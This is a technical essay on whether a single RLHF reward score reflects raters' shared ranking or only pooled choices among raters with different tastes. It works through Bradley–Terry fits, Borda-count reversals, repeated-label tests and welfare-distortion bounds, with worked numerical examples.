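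Another argument for a single policy doesn't depend on people having the same preferences. Shirali and colleagues, who criticise the homogeneity assumption, accept that one policy for everyone may be better when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. This may justify using a single score, but it doesn't explain why people's choices would produce one.

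### Where raters are likely to agree

A shared ranking is most plausible when raters judge a fact. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, raters decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Three people judged each attempt independently and wrote down their reasons, and more experienced researchers settled disagreements. This procedure makes sense if there is a right answer, because a rater who disagrees has probably missed something.

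Clear errors should also lead raters to similar rankings. Raters who like different styles can still agree that an answer is worse if it invents a source or runs to five paragraphs when the user asked for two. They are also likely to agree when one answer is better in every respect, but less likely to when they have to weigh accuracy against readability.

But developers now often check mathematics and code automatically, so the comparisons that still need people are likely to include more matters of judgement, where there is less reason to expect a shared ranking.

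### Agreement that developers produce

Raters may also agree because a developer has told them what to prefer. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT raters, gave them detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It asked them to work out what the prompt's writer wanted. Two raters with different tastes can agree on that because it doesn't depend on what they like themselves.

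OpenAI also told raters how to weigh competing goals. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers one way for training and the opposite way for evaluation. OpenAI therefore decided at least part of the ranking that raters shared.

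Discussion can produce agreement too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80 percent on the easiest, and about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed. Some discussions may have revealed a mistake that one researcher had missed, and so uncovered an agreement that already existed. Others may have created a new agreement by settling a matter of taste, such as how much detail a summary should include. The 95 percent figure doesn't show how much of the agreement was new.

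Developers can also choose raters who already agree with them. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how OpenAI's researchers labelled a small set of data themselves, then hired the applicants whose labels were closest to their own. The soft cutoff for agreement was 75 percent. OpenAI also looked for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers commonly screen raters for agreement with each other and with experts.

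Screening can greatly increase agreement between raters. Suppose 60 percent of applicants prefer short answers, 40 percent prefer long ones, and the researchers prefer short ones. Two random applicants will agree about length 52 percent of the time. If the researchers hire only people who agree with them, every pair of raters will agree about length. The reward model will then learn from a shared ranking that 40 percent of the original applicants would reject.

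Screening probably wasn't the main reason OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with each other. The second group of raters had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed at least as often as the screened group did. The instructions and the raters' own preferences remain possible explanations, but we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

The developer's role in producing the agreement matters only for some tasks. Instructions that help raters notice false statements make the score a better measure of something most users want anyway. If the developer tells raters how long or how cautious an answer should be, a shared ranking still explains the single score, but it is the developer's ranking.

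Outsiders usually can't tell how much of the agreement behind a current model is of this kind. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed three years of public documents on six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The developers all aimed for helpful, harmless and truthful answers, but rarely explained which goal should come first when these goals conflict. They also disclosed little about how they chose and trained their raters, and the more recent documents were less open about human feedback.

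## The view that pooling produces the single score

The shared-ranking explanation requires raters to agree, either on their own or because a developer told them what to prefer. Pooling can explain the single score even if raters disagree, because a reward model has no input for the rater. It must give an answer the same score for everyone, and fitting can only change what that score is.

William Revelle gives an extreme case in the documentation for a program that fits a one-dimensional scale to people's rankings. He fits the scale to 100 random orders, and by the program's own measure the fit is "practically perfect, even though the data are meaningless". In random orders each option beats every other about half the time, which is what a scale with nearly equal scores for all the options predicts.

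When raters' rankings are random, the options get nearly equal scores. But raters who don't share a ranking can also produce well-separated scores, and the Bradley–Terry model can fit their pooled choices exactly.

### Fixed tastes that look like random error

Suppose rater i values answer j at

v_ij = q_j + e_ij

Here q_j is the answer's common quality, which is the same for every rater, and e_ij is rater i's personal taste for the answer. The taste is fixed, so a rater who saw the same two answers a hundred times would pick the same one every time. Nobody in this model makes mistakes. The vertical share is the part of the variation in values that comes from common quality:

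vertical share = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

Now suppose the tastes are independent of each other and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a taste is below t is exp(−e^(−t)), so the chance that a rater values b at less than x is exp(−e^(q_b − x)). To find the chance that the rater prefers a, we take every value x that the rater might put on a, multiply its probability density by the chance that b is worth less than x, and add up the results:

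P(a preferred to b) = ∫ e^(q_a − x) · exp(−e^(q_a − x)) · exp(−e^(q_b − x)) dx

The last two factors combine into exp(−(e^(q_a) + e^(q_b)) · e^(−x)), and the integral comes to

e^(q_a) / (e^(q_a) + e^(q_b)) = σ(q_a − q_b)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the common qualities as the scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the derivation to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967. In the taste model, σ(q_a − q_b) is the fraction of raters who always pick a, whereas people usually read it as the chance that a rater picks a on a given occasion.

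The rows below keep the spread of tastes the same (a variance of about 1.64) and change only the common qualities.

| Common quality of a, b, c | Vertical share | a over b | a over c | Raters whose own order is a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.4% | 52% | 55% | 19% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 29% | 73% | 88% | 49% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 62% | 88% | 98% | 76% |

In the top row, personal taste accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation. Only 19 percent of raters hold the order a, b, c, compared with the 17 percent who would if all six orders were equally common. The pooled choices still follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as they do in the other two rows, so a good fit doesn't show how large the vertical share is.

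The gaps between scores grow with the vertical share, but a developer cannot infer the vertical share from the gaps alone, because e_ij could instead be a random error that changes at every comparison. The integral and the scores would be the same, but the raters' lasting evaluations would be identical to one another, so the vertical share would be 100 percent in every row.

Normally distributed tastes lead to a similar result. If their standard deviation is s, the difference between two independent tastes has a standard deviation of s√2, and

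P(a preferred to b) = Φ((q_a − q_b) / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and it also holds however small the vertical share. Hamilton and colleagues note that in practice the two models usually fit very similarly. In the middle row of the table, for example, the Thurstone–Mosteller model would predict 89 percent for a over c instead of 88. Which curve is more natural depends on how impressions form. An impression that averages many small reactions tends towards the normal curve, and one that depends on the single strongest reaction typically tends towards the Gumbel.

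L. L. Thurstone, the psychologist after whom the model is named, began *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) with a single observer who compares the same two things many times, so the proportions describe one person's inconsistency. A year later, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he explained how to apply the law to a group in which each member judges each pair only once. The proportions then also reflect differences in taste between people.

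Independence is a strong assumption. It means that a rater's taste for one answer doesn't help predict their taste for any other, but someone who likes one short answer probably likes other short answers too. If two answers appeal to the same people, the tastes for them mostly cancel out in a comparison, so a small difference in quality can produce a lopsided vote. A scale with one number per answer can't represent such relationships between answers. Fitting one to correlated tastes still produces a score for each answer, but the fit will generally be imperfect.

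### Two camps and a clean majority order

Personal tastes can also divide raters into camps. Suppose 70 percent of raters rank answer a above b above c, 30 percent rank them in reverse, and nobody makes mistakes. Then a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with 70 percent of the choices. The majority order has no cycles, and the pooled choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The average win rates, or Borda counts, are 70, 50 and 30 percent, so a fitted score also ranks the answers a, b, c if raters compare every pair equally often.

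The Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit these choices exactly, because it requires the odds to multiply. Odds of 7 to 3 for a over b and again for b over c imply odds of 49 to 9 for a over c, or 84 percent. Fitting the model with equal weight on all three pairs gives a, b and c scores of about 1.15, 0.58 and 0, which predict 64 percent for each neighbouring pair and 76 percent for a over c.

A developer would have trouble noticing the problem because the fitted scores have an average log-loss of 0.619, and no model without information about the rater could get below 0.611. A model given each rater's camp could reduce the loss to zero.

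The pooled choices would be the same if every rater ranked the answers a, b, c but picked the lower-ranked one in 30 percent of comparisons, no matter how far apart the two answers were. So the misfit isn't evidence that the raters fall into two groups either.

### Perfect data without raters

Pukdee and colleagues describe a way to guarantee that data fit the Bradley–Terry model, and it doesn't involve raters at all. A developer uses one generator to produce good answers and another to produce bad ones. Each record takes a winner from the good generator and, independently, a loser from the bad one. Suppose the generators produce three answers to a prompt at these invented rates:

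| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good generator | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Bad generator | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Good rate divided by bad rate | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |

The pair with a as winner and b as loser has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the reverse has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds of a over b are 3 to 1. The same calculation gives 5 to 1 for b over c and 15 to 1 for a over c. The odds multiply as the model requires (3 × 5 = 15), and each answer's score is the logarithm of its ratio in the bottom row.

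Pukdee and colleagues prove that this works whenever the winner and the loser are independent given the prompt. They also prove the converse, that any choice probabilities that fit the Bradley–Terry model could come from some pair of independent generators. In this example, the score shows how much more often one program produces an answer than another does, and the data includes nobody's ranking. The guarantee doesn't hold if the winner depends on the loser, for example because someone wrote the better answer by editing the worse one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating such data as a warning that the model may not fit.

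When the model doesn't fit, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry distribution. For a pair that raters decide in favour of y with probability ω, and for which the scores predict p, the distance is the KL divergence

ω · log(ω/p) + (1 − ω) · log((1 − ω)/(1 − p))

and training minimises its average over the pairs in the data. The scores of 1.15, 0.58 and 0 for the two camps are the solution in that case.

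Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation. They altered a set of choice probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the closest Bradley–Terry scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training came about as close to those scores on the altered data as on the original. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered data and 2.8 for the original. So scores can settle as data accumulate even when the model is wrong.

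Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty ways to arrive at the Bradley–Terry formula. In one, two teams score at random at constant rates, and the first to score wins. Because so many processes lead to the same formula, a good fit to a set of choices is weak evidence of which process produced them.

### What anonymous choices leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much anonymous choices can reveal. They record a choice of a over b as +1 and the opposite choice as −1, and describe each pair of answers with three quantities:

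- μ is the average label across all raters.
- τ is the persistent disagreement. Each rater has an average label that they would give if they answered many times, and τ is the variance of those averages across raters.
- α is how often raters have no strict preference, in which case a forced choice amounts to a coin toss.

The pooled chance of choosing a is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so anonymous choices reveal only μ. The other two can take any values that satisfy

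α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If raters pick a in 70 percent of comparisons, μ is 0.4, and τ can be anything from 0, where all raters lean towards a equally, to 0.84, where 70 percent of raters always pick a and the rest never do. The pooled choices would also be the same if 40 percent of raters always picked a and the other 60 percent had no preference and chose at random.

More anonymous data, whether on the same pair or on others, won't help tell such populations apart. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test for distinguishing two of them must be wrong at least half the time on one of the two. A developer has reason to treat these populations differently, because random error should be averaged out, persistent disagreement may call for personalised answers, and a lack of preference may mean that the prompt needs clarifying.

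Assuming a particular form for people's tastes doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that answers have known features, such as length, and that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. If half the raters have weights β and the other half have −β, the votes on every pair of answers split evenly, as they would if nobody cared about any of the features.

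The proposed remedy is to ask each rater to choose the best of three answers. For example, a short, a medium and a long answer might have length features of −1, 0 and 1, with half the raters giving length a weight of 3 and half a weight of −3. Every two-way comparison then splits evenly. But when raters choose among all three, half tend to prefer the long answer and half the short one, so they pick the medium answer only 5 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for raters indifferent to length.

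Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics. Under it, single choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of raters' weights, provided that the answers' features vary enough and the weights are unrelated to which answers raters see. In a simulation with two exactly opposite personality types, models trained on best-of-three choices predicted 58 percent of each type's preferences, while models trained on two-way choices predicted 52 percent for one type and 55 percent for the other. For a third type, best-of-three choices did slightly worse, at 63 percent compared with 65.

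*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for normally distributed values. Choices between two answers are consistent with infinitely many patterns of correlation between the values that people put on different answers, but choices of the best of three answers identify the pattern.

Even with best-of-three choices, these methods rely on an assumed form for the random error. If raters had fixed, independent Gumbel tastes on top of their weights, one choice from each rater would look the same as if those tastes were errors. Economists have found similar limits in other markets. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, make no assumption about product features and find that choices from varying sets of options only partly identify how many people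 hold each ranking. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, identifies more by assuming that each person imperfectly follows one of a small number of preferences.

Anonymous choices can even fail to show which answer has the higher average reward. Suppose 80 percent of raters value a above b by 1, and 20 percent value b above a by 8. Together they choose a over b 58 percent of the time, just as they would if everyone valued a above b by 0.34. But on average they value b above a by 0.8. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward without information about the raters.

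### Asking the same rater twice

Raters with different but fixed tastes contradict each other, but only random error makes them contradict themselves as well. Lasting disagreement can therefore be separated from error by comparing how often raters contradict each other with how often they contradict themselves.

Let p_i be the chance that rater i picks a over b on any one occasion, and let p̄ be the average of p_i across raters. Two different raters disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). A rater who answers twice gives two different answers with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), if the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Averaged across raters, this is 2p̄ − 2 · average(p_i²). Subtracting it from the disagreement between raters leaves

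2 · (average(p_i²) − p̄²) = 2 · Var(p_i)

With labels of +1 and −1, rater i's average label is 2p_i − 1. The variance of these averages, τ, is 4 · Var(p_i), so the difference between the two rates is τ/2. Saravanan and colleagues give the same result.

The four groups of raters in this table are invented. Each picks a over b 70 percent of the time overall.

| Raters | Two raters disagree | A rater disagrees with themselves | Difference | τ |
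|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pick a 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always pick a, 30% always pick b | 42% | 0% | 42 points | 0.84 |
| Half pick a 85% of the time, half 55% | 42% | 37.5% | 4.5 points | 0.09 |
| 90% pick a 75% of the time, 10% pick it 25% | 42% | 37.5% | 4.5 points | 0.09 |

Anonymous choices can't distinguish any of these groups. A second answer from each rater separates the first two completely but leaves the last two indistinguishable. In the third row, all the raters lean towards a, though not equally strongly. In the fourth, a tenth of them lean towards b. Some persistent disagreement is therefore compatible with a shared ranking, and two answers per rater aren't always enough to tell whether raters rank the options differently or differ only in how certain they are. More answers from the same raters would help, because they reveal more about the distribution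 of p_i across raters than its variance.

Estimating average persistent disagreement takes fairly little data, only three labels per pair, two from one rater and one from another. Three labels reveal almost nothing about one pair, but over 2,500 pairs they would estimate the average difference to within about three percentage points. Classifying a single pair takes far more data. The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires about 6,800 repeated pairs of labels and 27,000 anonymous ones for a developer to be 95 percent sure of placing τ and α on the correct side of a threshold, if each is at least 0.15 away from it. The guarantee covers the worst case, and their simulations used no more than 64 repeats per pair alongside 512 anonymous labels.

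The method can go wrong if raters remember their first judgment and repeat it, because random error then looks like lasting taste. A habit of picking whichever answer is shown first has the same effect if the order stays the same. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) guards against both problems by showing raters the same pair again after a long delay and in reverse order. Its raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. They were highly consistent with themselves, but their agreement with each other on overall similarity was only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Persistent disagreement would produce this pattern.

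The method of Shirali and colleagues needs two choices from the same person, but these can concern different prompts, so raters don't have to judge the same pair twice. They train a model to predict the probability of each combination of choices, then apply it to the case where both choices concern the same pair. This gives Var(p_i), which they convert into a variance of reward gaps by dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve. The model has to generalise correctly to repeated pairs, which may not appear in its training data.

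Repeating a comparison doesn't show why raters contradict themselves. A rater who finds two answers equally good can look just like one who has a preference but often makes mistakes. Letting raters say that they have no preference separates these cases. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both repeats and this option to tell reliably when to average out error, personalise or ask for clarification.

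Saravanan and colleagues point out that persistent disagreement can also arise because raters interpret the task differently or apply different standards, not only because their tastes differ. If clearer instructions made the disagreement disappear, the raters might have shared a ranking on the question the developer meant to ask.

### How the shared-ranking view can reply

Someone who thinks a shared ranking explains the single score can object that pooling doesn't explain why the scores differ as much as they do. A model with one output must give each answer a number, but those numbers could be nearly equal. If raters agreed on nothing, the taste model would give every answer the same score.

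Lopsided choices limit how much raters can disagree. If raters pick a over b 95 percent of the time, at most 10 percent of them can have a 50 percent or greater chance of picking b, because a larger group would by itself push b's share above 5 percent. If raters pick a 70 percent of the time, the limit rises to 60 percent of them, which rules out very little. A large score gap between two answers can therefore be good evidence of agreement, but only if raters compared those two answers directly. If the two camps had compared only a with b and b with c, the fitted scores would predict that a beats c 84 percent of the time, even though 30 percent of the raters always prefer c.

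Another reply is that a shared ranking predicts a good fit, which is true if raters also see the same gaps between answers and make errors of the right form. But fixed, independent Gumbel tastes predict an equally good fit, so the fit doesn't favour either explanation. The tests by Tang and colleagues also show that real choices don't fit perfectly.

Repeat labels are a better test because the two explanations predict different results. Raters who share a ranking and see similar gaps should contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, but much less often if fixed tastes drive their choices. Finding almost no persistent disagreement on pairs with a clear majority would confirm that raters agree about those pairs, which a good fit cannot do.

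Agreement among raters would not show that the single score depends on that agreement. To test this, a developer could give the model an input identifying the rater, so it could learn a different reward function for each person. If the functions were nearly the same, the single score would reflect similar preferences among the raters.

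## The view that one score misrepresents raters who differ

When raters have different reward functions, fitting one score per answer gives an order closer to some raters' preferences than to others'. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, their average win rate against the answers in the comparison set. This order can differ from the order of average utility, because a rater who cares enormously about a choice adds little more to a win rate than one who cares moderately.

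### Why the scores follow Borda counts

With equal numbers of comparisons, as Tang and colleagues proved, fitted scores follow average win rates because each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. The same reasoning works when some answers appear more often than others, if the developer draws both answers in each comparison from the same distribution. Let D(z) be the share of answer z. At the minimum of the log-loss, every answer y satisfies

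Σ D(z) · P(y preferred to z) = Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sums run over all the answers z. The left side is y's Borda count, and the right side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

Shirali and colleagues prove the same for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. Relative to the reference model, DPO most increases the probability of the answers with the highest Borda counts. Both results assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

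Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters never make mistakes, an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. A rater's favourite answer gets the same percentile whether the rater loves it or finds it barely better than the rest. If raters make random errors, their choices carry some information about how strongly they prefer an answer, because they choose more consistently when the gap is large. But the logistic curve flattens out, which compresses the largest gaps.

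### When the middle option wins

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equally common types of rater, who differ in how long they like summaries to be.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's utility | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's utility | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.9% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. In comparisons with short summaries, types A and C each prefer medium by 1 unit of utility and pick it 73 percent of the time, 23 points above an even split. Type B prefers short by 3 units and picks medium 5 percent of the time, 45 points below an even split. In percentage points, the two mild preferences add up to 46, slightly more than the 45 from the one strong preference.

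The margin is tiny, so a policy trained on these scores would give the three lengths almost equally often. With β at 1 and a reference model that treats the lengths equally, a policy trained on average utility would give short summaries 1.4 times as often as medium ones. The main problem with the fitted score here is therefore that it hides the difference between short and medium, and the reversal of their order matters less. The reversal would matter more if the developer replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, which Halpern and colleagues say is common, because medium would then win every comparison with the other two lengths.

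### When the order depends on what raters compare

In another example from Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types and three answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's utility | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's utility | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Raters choose answer 2 over answer 1 in 50.2 percent of the comparisons between them. But answer 1 wins 57 percent of its comparisons with answer 3, while answer 2 wins 52 percent. If answer 3 makes up 2 percent of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, the direct comparisons between answers 1 and 2 decide the order, and answer 2 scores higher. If answer 3's share rises to 4 percent, the comparisons with it count for enough to put answer 1 ahead. The order changes even though no rater has changed their mind, and collecting more data with the same shares would give the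 same result.

The order also depends on how consistent raters are. When all three answers are equally common, answer 1 has a higher Borda count than answer 2. If every rater became less consistent, so that a utility gap of 2 had the effect that a gap of 1 has now, answer 2 would come first, matching average utility. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps, so the order follows average utility more closely when choices are noisier.

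Developers don't fully control the sampling shares, because language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Each paraphrase adds comparisons against what is effectively the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many similar alternatives, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often the order is this fragile for real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each response option, then calculated Borda counts under different sampling shares. Changing the shares could alter the order on 306 questions, or 20 percent, and the top option on 136. For half of those 306, moving less than 23 percent of the sampling probability from one option to another was enough to change the order.

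One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With equal shares of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, the third option had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. The average of the groups' estimated rewards was highest for "not at all likely". The two rules can therefore disagree on realistic distributions of opinion. The example is weaker evidence about AI answers, because respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing something for everyone to receive, and the researchers inferred the rewards from a model of choice.

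### Why average utility is the benchmark

In these examples, a departure from average utility counts as a mistake, which needs an argument. Shirali and colleagues start from the fact that adding a constant to all of one rater's utilities doesn't change that rater's choice probabilities. It therefore shouldn't change how a rule for combining utilities ranks the options.

Most rules fail this test. Suppose answer *a* is worth 1 to Ana and 5 to Bea, and answer *b* is worth 2 to Ana and 3 to Bea. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities, scores *a* at 5 and *b* at 6, so *b* wins. If we add 10 to both of Ana's utilities, the products become 55 and 36, and *a* wins. A rule that adds utilities scores them at 6 and 5 before the change and 16 and 15 after it, so *a* wins both times.

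Their Proposition 3.1 generalizes this. Let f be a rule that turns the raters' utilities for an answer into one number. If adding constants to the raters' utilities never changes how f orders the answers, the difference in f between two answers can depend only on how much each rater's utility differs between them. Under weak conditions, such as continuity, f must then be a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant. This rules out Nash welfare and judging each answer by its worst-off rater. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because they think unequal ones would need a strong justification.

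The proposition doesn't prove that average utility is the only defensible target. Shirali and colleagues note that Borda count also keeps its order when we add constants. The proposition doesn't cover Borda count because an answer's count also depends on the utilities of the other answers. This dependence is also why the count changes with the sampling shares.

The argument also relies on comparing utilities between people, with random error as the unit. Doubling a rater's utilities makes their choices more consistent, while adding a constant has no effect. A gap of 1 means a rater picks the better answer 73 percent of the time. Suppose Ana and Cleo care equally about brevity, but Ana is careful and picks the shorter answer 95 percent of the time, while Cleo is tired and picks it 73 percent of the time. The model gives Ana a gap of 2.9 and Cleo a gap of 1, so averaging their utilities counts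 Ana's preference almost three times as heavily.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time raters take to choose as a further indication of how strongly they feel. It explicitly assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before deciding, which is equivalent to giving them all the same level of random error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) instead attributes differences in consistency entirely to how reliably raters follow a shared reward function, so in its model a single score is still the right target. One rater's choices alone can't show whether the rater feels strongly or judges reliably, because the formula contains only the product of strength and reliability.

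### How much welfare a single score can lose

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when raters fall into groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has prediction errors that more data can't remove. But these errors don't necessarily lead to poor answers. If all raters have the same favourite answer, a reward model can get every score difference wrong and still rank that answer first.

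Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the welfare loss directly. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the method's policy. They put every rater's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a rater picks x over y with probability σ(λ(u(x) − u(y))). λ is the same for every rater, and a higher λ means more consistent choices.

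They prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

when there are many possible answers. The proof hides a valuable answer among worthless-looking ones. For example, let λ be 5, and suppose that a fifth of raters value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When raters compare a with any other answer, the minority nearly always picks a and the majority leans mildly against it, and the choices split almost exactly evenly. Everyone is indifferent between the other answers, so those choices split evenly too. Nothing in the data distinguishes a, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. A method that has to guess among many answers will probably miss it and get about 40 percent of the available welfare.

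The table gives this limit for several values of λ, and the most that Borda count can lose when no penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

| λ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound on Borda count's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

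For large λ, the worst case for Borda count is at least about λ, which is twice the limit for any method. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons with any rival policy, reaches the limit exactly.

With the penalty, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with λ. To illustrate the example from Gölz and colleagues with numbers, let λ be 5 again. Suppose 97 percent of raters value answer a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, and the other 3 percent value b at 1 and the rest at 0. Raters prefer a to b 71 percent of the time, and a's average utility is over six times b's. But if 99 percent of the sampled answers are c, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how they do against c. Because b wins 3.6 percent of those comparisons and a wins 3.2 percent, the reward model scores b above a. This would be harmless if the policy could give everyone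 c. But if the reference model almost never produces c, the penalty stops training from raising c's probability by much. Training then mostly affects the choice between a and b, and it favors b because b has the higher score.

These bounds are for the worst possible populations, so they don't measure how much existing reward models lose. An experiment by Shirali and colleagues suggests that the loss can be much smaller. They relabelled a public set of chatbot comparisons as if equal numbers of raters liked long, short and medium-length text, then trained a reward model on the pooled choices. It agreed with the average reward on 89.6 percent of test pairs. Training only on choices that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9 percent. Policies trained with DPO did worse, at 67.4 and 71.7 percent respectively. The raters were simulated and differed only in the length they preferred, so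 the experiment doesn't show how pooling affects the disagreements that real raters have.

Repeated comparisons by each rater can remove the loss in principle. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how to rank language models by average utility when λ is known. The number of times each user must repeat a comparison grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between models. But developers rarely collect such data. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three votes per user on average, and those votes were not necessarily repeats.

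### The cost when tastes are independent

In the taste model from the previous section, rater i values answer j at q_j + e_ij, its common quality plus a personal taste. This model gives a typical loss rather than a worst case. If both parts are independent and normally distributed, and are scaled so that the values have a variance of 1, then the variance of q is the vertical share, v, and the variance of e is 1 − v. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when tastes are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, the fitted score ranks answers by average utility, which in this model is common quality.

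Now suppose a system generates n answers and gives the rater one of them. A random answer is worth 0 on average. Let M be the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 when n is 10. Choosing by the rater's own values gives

E[max over j of (q_j + e_ij)] = M

because the values have a standard deviation of 1. Choosing by common quality gives the best q, whose average is √v · M because q has a standard deviation of √v. The rater's taste for the chosen answer adds nothing on average, because the choice didn't depend on it. The rater therefore gets

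√v · M / M = √v

of the gain from choosing by their own values, however many answers there are. If a third of the variation is vertical, the common score delivers 0.58 of the possible gain. If two thirds is vertical, it delivers 0.82. Even at a tenth it delivers 0.32, so a small amount of agreement goes a surprisingly long way.

A personal score would also have to be accurate to beat the common one. If a system's estimate of a rater's values has correlation ρ with the true values, choosing by the estimate delivers a fraction ρ of the gain from choosing by the true values. At a vertical share of two thirds, a personal score does better than the common one only if its correlation is above 0.82, which may be hard to reach with a handful of comparisons per person.

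### The cost when tastes cluster

The loss from using a single score is spread evenly if people's tastes are independent, but some people bear most of it if their tastes consistently differ from the average in the same direction across answers.

Suppose an answer has a common quality q and a style g, both normally distributed. It is worth q + g to 70 percent of raters and q − g to the other 30 percent, so the average rater values it at q + 0.4g. If q has a variance of 0.21 and g a variance of 0.79, the vertical share is about a third, as in the earlier calculation. A score that ranks answers perfectly by average utility again delivers, on average, 0.58 of the possible gain. But the majority gets 0.91 of its possible gain and the minority gets −0.18, so people in the minority would be better off with an answer picked at random. In this model that happens whenever the variance of q is less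 than 0.4 times the variance of g.

Even a perfect average can harm a minority, and Borda count can make the harm worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The assistant learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the students who need them. In a similar example from Shirali and colleagues, 90 percent of raters value one answer at 1, while the other 10 percent find it offensive and value it at −10. All raters value a second answer at 0.5. The first answer has the lower average utility, −0.1 compared with 0.5, but raters pick it over the second 56 percent of the time.

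Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found that training one policy for everybody can harm subgroups. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treated the ratings as utilities, and simulated one comparison per person. They then trained policies to serve coffees, limiting how far each policy could move from serving all four equally often. Two methods that learned a single shared policy raised average welfare above that of a random choice, but lowered it for several subgroups defined by features such as age and coffee expertise. In the worst-off group, the best fixed policy for that group would have produced 1.28 and 1.25 times the welfare of the two shared policies, and 1.12 times that of a random choice. A policy that could treat groups differently reduced this ratio to 1.08.

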